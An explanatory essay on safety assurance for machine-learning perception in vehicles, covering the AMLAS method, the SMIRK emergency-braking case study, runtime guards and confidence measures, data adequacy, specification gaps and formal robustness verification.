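Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) reported in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* what they believe was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a car simulator. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, YOLOv5, a later version of the detector on Adelard's golf cart, checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the part of the image around the object and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in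 the training data, so the system does not brake. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", such as an emergency stop for a traffic cone.

The team chose easy conditions: a rural road on a clear day, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator supplied eight human figures, each of which moved through 616 scenarios, and five plain shapes such as cones and cubes. Three figures went into the development data and two into the internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the verification data, and engineers from a separate company ran the verification. The results were as follows:

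| Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The 93% in the safety requirement began as an illustrative figure in the AMLAS example, although Borg and colleagues say they confirmed in a feasibility analysis and in system tests that it suited SMIRK.

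SMIRK did not meet the last requirement in the table as written, although its developers conclude that it met them all. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the developers tested against a limit of 3%, and the complete component reached 2.3%. In the Adelard templates' terms, this is a rebutting defeater, which the developers could answer by improving the component or defending the looser limit.

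Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian shows a more worrying problem. The anomaly detector added 2,762 missed detections to those of the pedestrian detector, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. No construction worker appeared in the development data, so the network may have been working as intended when it rejected him as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues discuss the weaker results for distant children, which they attribute to the small number of pixels, but they don't discuss this pattern. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames show. In the system tests, the car did brake for the construction worker in all four basic scenarios that included him, so the fault may be rare in practice. It still deserves its own defeater, because the average over three figures hides it.

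The results also bear on voting over frames, because they show that the assumption of independent errors is badly wrong for SMIRK's pedestrian detector. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 210 of 152,186 images within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about three of the roughly 152,000 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did. Many of the misses were probably of people entering or leaving the camera's view, who stay at the edge of the image for several frames. The published figures don't show how often a majority vote would have failed.

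In the system tests, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a plain shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car had hardly slowed when it hit. Both tests count as passes, because the safety requirement is that SMIRK starts braking when a collision is imminent.

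Many of the team's difficulties involved data and measurement. A simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so the detector saw very few objects other than pedestrians. The team had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell people from plain shapes. The team also spent a long time agreeing on what the scores meant, because a detection counts as false if its box overlaps the true box too little, even when there is a person inside it. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

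Liability concerns made the industrial partners reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply responsibility, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. This weakens a safety case because a reader's confidence in a review can depend on who carried it out.

Even this very simple system needed all 34 of the documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes. The trial shows that an outside team can complete the process, but it hardly tests claim G5.6. SMIRK's test platform represents its operating platform because both are the same simulator, which would not be the case for a real car.

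### Later versions and explicit challenges

York has continued to develop and promote AMLAS. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists applications to wildfire detection by satellite and to sepsis treatment, and offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case automatically as developers work through the stages. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present the method again in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, with road signs as the main example. They keep the six stages and say they are concerned mainly with traditional machine learning, not generative models such as chatbots. Their key to the GSN symbols includes the assurance claim point but no symbol for a challenge. York has separate guidance for the system around the component, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems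 in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated.

Explicit challenges came in a separate paper, *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023). It uses an extension of GSN in which a dotted arrow links a challenge to the claim, evidence or strategy it disputes. If the challenge proves valid, its target becomes "defeated". The idea is much the same as in the Adelard templates, which Philippa Ryan Conmy had worked on earlier with Bloomfield and colleagues.

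Hawkins and Ryan Conmy go through the safety case for a vehicle's object detector and ask what could defeat each part of it after deployment. Their example includes a claim almost identical to G5.6, that the test platform represents the vehicle. The challenge to this claim is that someone has changed the vehicle since the tests, and the evidence of that would be a vehicle change report. Another challenge is that the detector's performance on the road falls short of its safety requirement.

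For each piece of possible counter-evidence, the engineers then decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what result should trigger a response. To monitor performance on the road, they would count missed detections across the fleet over a set period. The operator can then tell when an argument that was sound at launch no longer holds.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy restrict their challenges to events during operation, although a team could use the same arrows to record a doubt at any time. The restriction matters for a flaw present from the start, such as correlated errors between frames. Fleet monitoring could expose the flaw, but only after vehicles had missed people on the road. If the team had challenged the voting argument before deployment, it would have gone back to its test footage.

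## Distribution shift, inadequate data and specification gaps

The Adelard templates contain a second list of 18 defeaters, this one for a sensor that uses machine learning to recognise objects. Some of them, such as flaws in the test equipment, could apply to any product. About half concern the three doubts that matter most for a learned component, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest possible answers to each:

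| Doubt | Step it attacks | Examples from the list | Suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | From test results to performance in use | Data distributions change over time; trials miss critical situations | Reassess the data regularly and keep collecting; inject faults based on known incidents |
| Inadequate data | From the data to the claims they support | Too few data; too little variety; no validation; relevant features missing | Longer trials; augmented data; labelling guidance; early reviews |
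| Specification gap | From what people want to what developers measure | Metrics are hard to compare and combine; metrics fail to measure safety | Further research; a justified link between metrics and safety |

The answers vary in quality. The only answer for metrics that are hard to compare is "further research", which a developer can't put in a safety case, so that defeater stays open. The list also omits the possibility that someone could have poisoned the data by planting misleading examples, although the templates mention this risk elsewhere.

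### Unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift undermines the side claim that the tests cover the conditions of use. Bloomfield and colleagues point out in a 2019 paper that nobody can predict all the inputs a model will receive. Safety engineers traditionally handle such doubts with separate layers of protection, so that no single part needs much trust. Bloomfield and colleagues did not yet know whether this was practicable for machine learning.

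By 2021, guards were Adelard's main answer to these problems. In its templates, they monitor the learned sensor and trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping. An environment guard checks whether the surroundings resemble those the developers trained the model for. A health guard checks for signs that the model's output is unreliable. A behaviour guard checks outputs against fixed limits, but it can't detect a wrong output that stays within them.

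The simplest environment guard is a light sensor. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector whose developers assume daylight. The car hands control to a human driver when the light drops below a set level. This deals well with the defeater "the images show only daylight", because engineers can test a light sensor by ordinary means. But this kind of guard covers only conditions that somebody has thought of and can measure. The light sensor can't detect, for example, whether pedestrians are wearing raincoats or carnival costumes.

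The recovery action needs scrutiny too. A driverless shuttle has no driver to take control, and SMIRK did not brake for a construction worker because its anomaly detector flagged the worker as unfamiliar.

For subtler changes, AMLAS suggests comparing inputs statistically with the training data or having the model report its confidence. The templates describe one way to train a network to do this. For each training image, the network produces a prediction *P* and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The training program then scores the adjusted answer

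*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

where *T* is the correct answer. Lowering *c* moves the adjusted answer towards the correct one, so the network in effect buys a hint. It pays for the hint through a penalty for low confidence, which developers scale by a factor *k*.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, so *T* = 1, and the network gives *P* = 0.2. At full confidence the adjusted answer is 0.2, but at *c* = 0.25 it is 0.8. If both penalties are logarithmic and *k* is 0.5, this drop in confidence reduces the total penalty from about 1.61 to 0.92. If *P* had been 0.95, the same drop would have raised the total from 0.05 to 0.71. The network therefore learns to assign low confidence to the kinds of image it gets wrong. In use there is no *T*, and the guard only checks whether *c* is above a threshold.

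Choosing that threshold is difficult because a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that the network is right 70% of the time, and a different *k* would shift all the values. Engineers have to find the threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes, which Bloomfield and colleagues say may be impractical for some applications. In the experiments they cite, the threshold that best picked out wrong answers on familiar images was close to the best one for spotting unfamiliar images. Developers may therefore not need to collect a large set of unfamiliar images, but this finding depends on what the researchers chose to count as unfamiliar.

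A threshold also trades safety against usefulness. The templates cite tests on German road signs in which some methods gave confident, correct answers for more than 80% of images and confident, wrong ones for fewer than 0.1%. These results are old and come from a limited data set, but a vehicle with that performance would need a safe fallback for up to a fifth of its images.

### Why a stable answer may still be wrong

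Attribution-based confidence is the templates' example of a health guard. It makes altered copies of an input, mostly changing the features that influenced the answer most, and calculates the fraction of copies that get the same label. If 180 of 200 copies are still labelled "pedestrian", the confidence is 0.9.

A high score shows that the input is far from the boundary between two labels, but the training data may have contained nothing similar. Suppose a classifier trained on people and dogs labels anything taller than a metre a person. It would label a four-metre statue a person, and changing the statue's height by a few centimetres would make no difference. The label for a child 1.02 metres tall would be much less stable, even if the training data included many children.

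For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues say that attribution-based confidence is unsuitable as an environment guard. They mention some evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that it would detect one that, like the statue, lies in a stable region.

Conformal prediction, another method in the templates, measures unfamiliarity more directly. It pairs a new input with each possible label and ranks how unusual each pair is compared with earlier examples. The resulting "confidence" can mislead. Suppose an image is more unusual than 97% of earlier examples if its label is "car", and more unusual than 99% if its label is "pedestrian". The method can report "car" with 99% confidence because it has nearly ruled out "pedestrian", even though "car" also fits poorly. A guard therefore also needs a second score, credibility, which would be close to zero here and reveal the poor fit.

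### When guard and sensor fail together

Suppose the shuttle's component misses a pedestrian on one crossing in 100, and the guard catches 99% of those misses. Together they fail once in 10,000 crossings. Now suppose half the misses happen in low sun, which also dazzles the guard, so it catches none of them. The combined failure rate rises to about one in 200 crossings, roughly 50 times as high.

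The templates list this shared weakness as a defeater for guards. Engineers can give the guard a different kind of input or a separate computer, or accept some dependence and allow for it when they calculate confidence. Learned confidence is particularly vulnerable to this weakness because it comes from the network it is supposed to check. In the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield and colleagues had already advised engineers not to assume that failures are independent and to use experimental data on correlation where possible.

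In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) recommend placing as little trust as possible in the learned component. They argue that there is no feasible way to validate that two perception systems fail independently, since some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Many proposed guards have no perception of their own and check planned actions against the main system's internal model of the vehicle's surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the guard will approve driving into them.

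Separate sensors don't solve the problem if the software combines their data badly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", and never established where she was heading.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a backup that uses no machine learning, such as radar that triggers emergency braking. Different learned systems can still work in front of it, but the safety case no longer depends on whether they are right. They only have to be good enough that the backup, which intervenes abruptly, rarely needs to act.

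Relying on a backup system moves much of the doubt to the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of driving conditions, but the vehicle then needs a reliable way to recognise which conditions it is in. Their most convincing suggestion is to change the task, for example by running a shuttle on its own isolated track. The shuttle would be less useful, but it would not need sophisticated perception.

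### Whether the data are good enough

Inadequate data can damage the case in two places. Wrong labels in the test set undermine the evidence, and missing conditions undercut the inference from the tests to use. The 2019 paper says little about either, beyond a call for developers to share training data, benchmarks and incident records. The templates ask whether the data are sufficient in amount, varied, validated and relevant. AMLAS turns similar questions into four kinds of requirement that developers must write down and check:

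- Relevance is how well the data match the intended setting. A model for British hospitals needs X-rays from the types of machine those hospitals use.
- Completeness is how far the data cover the ways in which the setting varies, such as sunlight, cloud and street lighting.
- Accuracy is whether the labels and measurements are right. This can require a convention, for example that labellers record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body nearest the road.
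- Balance is how the examples are spread over categories and over features such as sex or weather.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate data balance with DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data were 93.6% from male patients. A model that was right for 95% of men and 60% of women (invented figures) would score about 93% on patients in that proportion, but only 77.5% in a hospital with equal numbers of men and women. Including equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not reveal the problem, because a data set with balanced categories can still be unbalanced in other ways, such as by sex.

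Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers may include more rare events in a dataset than occur in use, so that the model learns to detect them. A score on data balanced this way doesn't estimate everyday performance, and neither does a score on AMLAS's deliberately difficult images.

On label accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images by Krause and colleagues. When the researchers replaced three specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the same specialists settled by adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30%. Better labels can also make a model look worse. If the shuttle's labellers had missed the same people in shadow as the component did, correcting the labels would raise the component's error count.

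Some remedies for inadequate data add less than they seem to. One example in AMLAS is rotating each chest X-ray in one-degree steps, up to 15 degrees, which can turn one image into 31 if it is rotated both ways. This helps if technicians sometimes position patients at an angle, but it adds no new patients. Another example is filling in missing blood pressure readings based on the patient's age. This makes patients look typical for their age, including those whose blood pressure was dangerously unusual. The templates' answer to a lack of variety, "Augment data sets", therefore needs its own defeater.

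### A full grid of road signs

AMLAS checks completeness by dividing the operating conditions into a grid. Its example is a component that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, from 0 to 70%. This gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

A team checking its data might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. The team can then collect such an image or explain why the gap is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues concede that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems.

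Even a full grid shows little about how often the component fails. If the test set has one image for each combination and the component gets them all right, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for any single combination is still 95%. Showing a rate below one in 100 for every combination separately would take about 300 images each, or five million in all. This calculation is pessimistic, since a component that reads a sign in light rain at noon will probably read it in light rain an hour later. But the developers would have to justify that assumption with something other than the full grid.

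The grid also depends on the categories the team chose. "50% hidden" may mean that a branch covers the sign's edge or its number. Dirt on the camera isn't in the grid, and adding it at five levels would raise the total to 84,280. The grid helps find gaps along the dimensions the team has listed, but AMLAS relies on expert knowledge to choose those dimensions, much as Adelard relies on a panel for its list of defeaters.

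### What the requirements leave out

Specification gaps cast doubt on the concretion step, in which developers replace a broad claim with one they can test. AMLAS uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements its developers work from. A learner driver told to watch for people near the crossing knows without further explanation that someone kneeling to tie a shoelace counts and that a person on a poster doesn't. For a learned component, the requirements and data have to settle such cases. They also have to settle how much risk is tolerable, which a driver or doctor would otherwise judge case by case.

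The experts who review the written requirements may not notice an omission, because they share the unspoken understanding that the requirements leave out.

Metrics can widen the specification gap by giving the same value to cases that differ in safety. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, but both count as one error. The templates give another example from YOLO, whose confidence in a detection combines the probability that an object is present with how well the box fits it. A confidence of 50% may mean that an object is certainly there but the box is poor, or that the box is perfect but there may be nothing in it. A car should brake in the first case, but it can't distinguish the two cases from the confidence value alone.

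The templates also cite a test in which an older version, YOLOv3, found 87% of traffic lights. That figure is outdated, but a newer score of the same kind would still not show how many of the missed lights were red.

AMLAS limits its performance requirements to outputs that matter for safety, and the templates call for a justified link between each metric and safety. Both are sensible, but developers must still do the main work of finding out how each kind of error affects the vehicle.

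### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification tries to replace some of this testing with proof. For perception, researchers concentrated on pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* has this property at an input *x* if

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* within a distance *η* of *x*

A robustness proof shows that no small change to a particular input alters the label. Adelard and York both doubted that such proofs provide much evidence of safety. York's reason was that a limit on pixel changes reveals little about the effects of rain. In the 2019 paper and the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield and colleagues object that the choice of the neighbourhood *η* is arbitrary and that the usual mathematical distances correspond poorly to what people see. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values without changing the scene. The proof covers only the neighbourhood of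 the chosen inputs, and nobody can list all future ones. It also doesn't rule out deliberate attacks, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it.

A more basic problem is that a network can be perfectly robust and still miss every pedestrian, by labeling every image "no pedestrian". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general point that an assurance case needs accurate perception, which is not the same as robustness.

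Proofs are more useful where engineers can write down the behaviour they want. AMLAS cites a neural network version of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to steer away from other aircraft. Verification could show that the network's advice was consistent across regions of its inputs. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted this kind of proof in 2019, but considered it infeasible for perception because perception is hard to specify.

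The objection that verification does not scale to large neural networks has weakened. The TIGARS notes describe one early method tried on a network with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, and another that reached hundreds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports more than a dozen verification tools for neural networks. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), each check of a network that controls a vehicle from camera images took less than a second. The networks met all five specifications in the basic check, but one network failed one specification when the check allowed for altered images. A developer could use that result because it concerns the vehicle's behavior and reveals a weakness that the basic check missed. However, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in their 2025 revision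 that guaranteed robustness had still not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car.

Researchers have also begun to prove properties of models under more realistic changes. The report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites several methods that deal with camera movement. This partly answers the complaint about *η*, since an engineer can compare half a degree of tilt with how much the camera mounting moves. Changes in weather are harder to handle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also states that simple equations often can't describe them, and combines machine learning with formal reasoning to verify robustness against them. Such a proof covers rain only as its formal description represents it, so the case still needs evidence that the description matches real rain on a lens. If the proof starts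 from the shuttle's 10,000 test images, it also can't cover a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in them.
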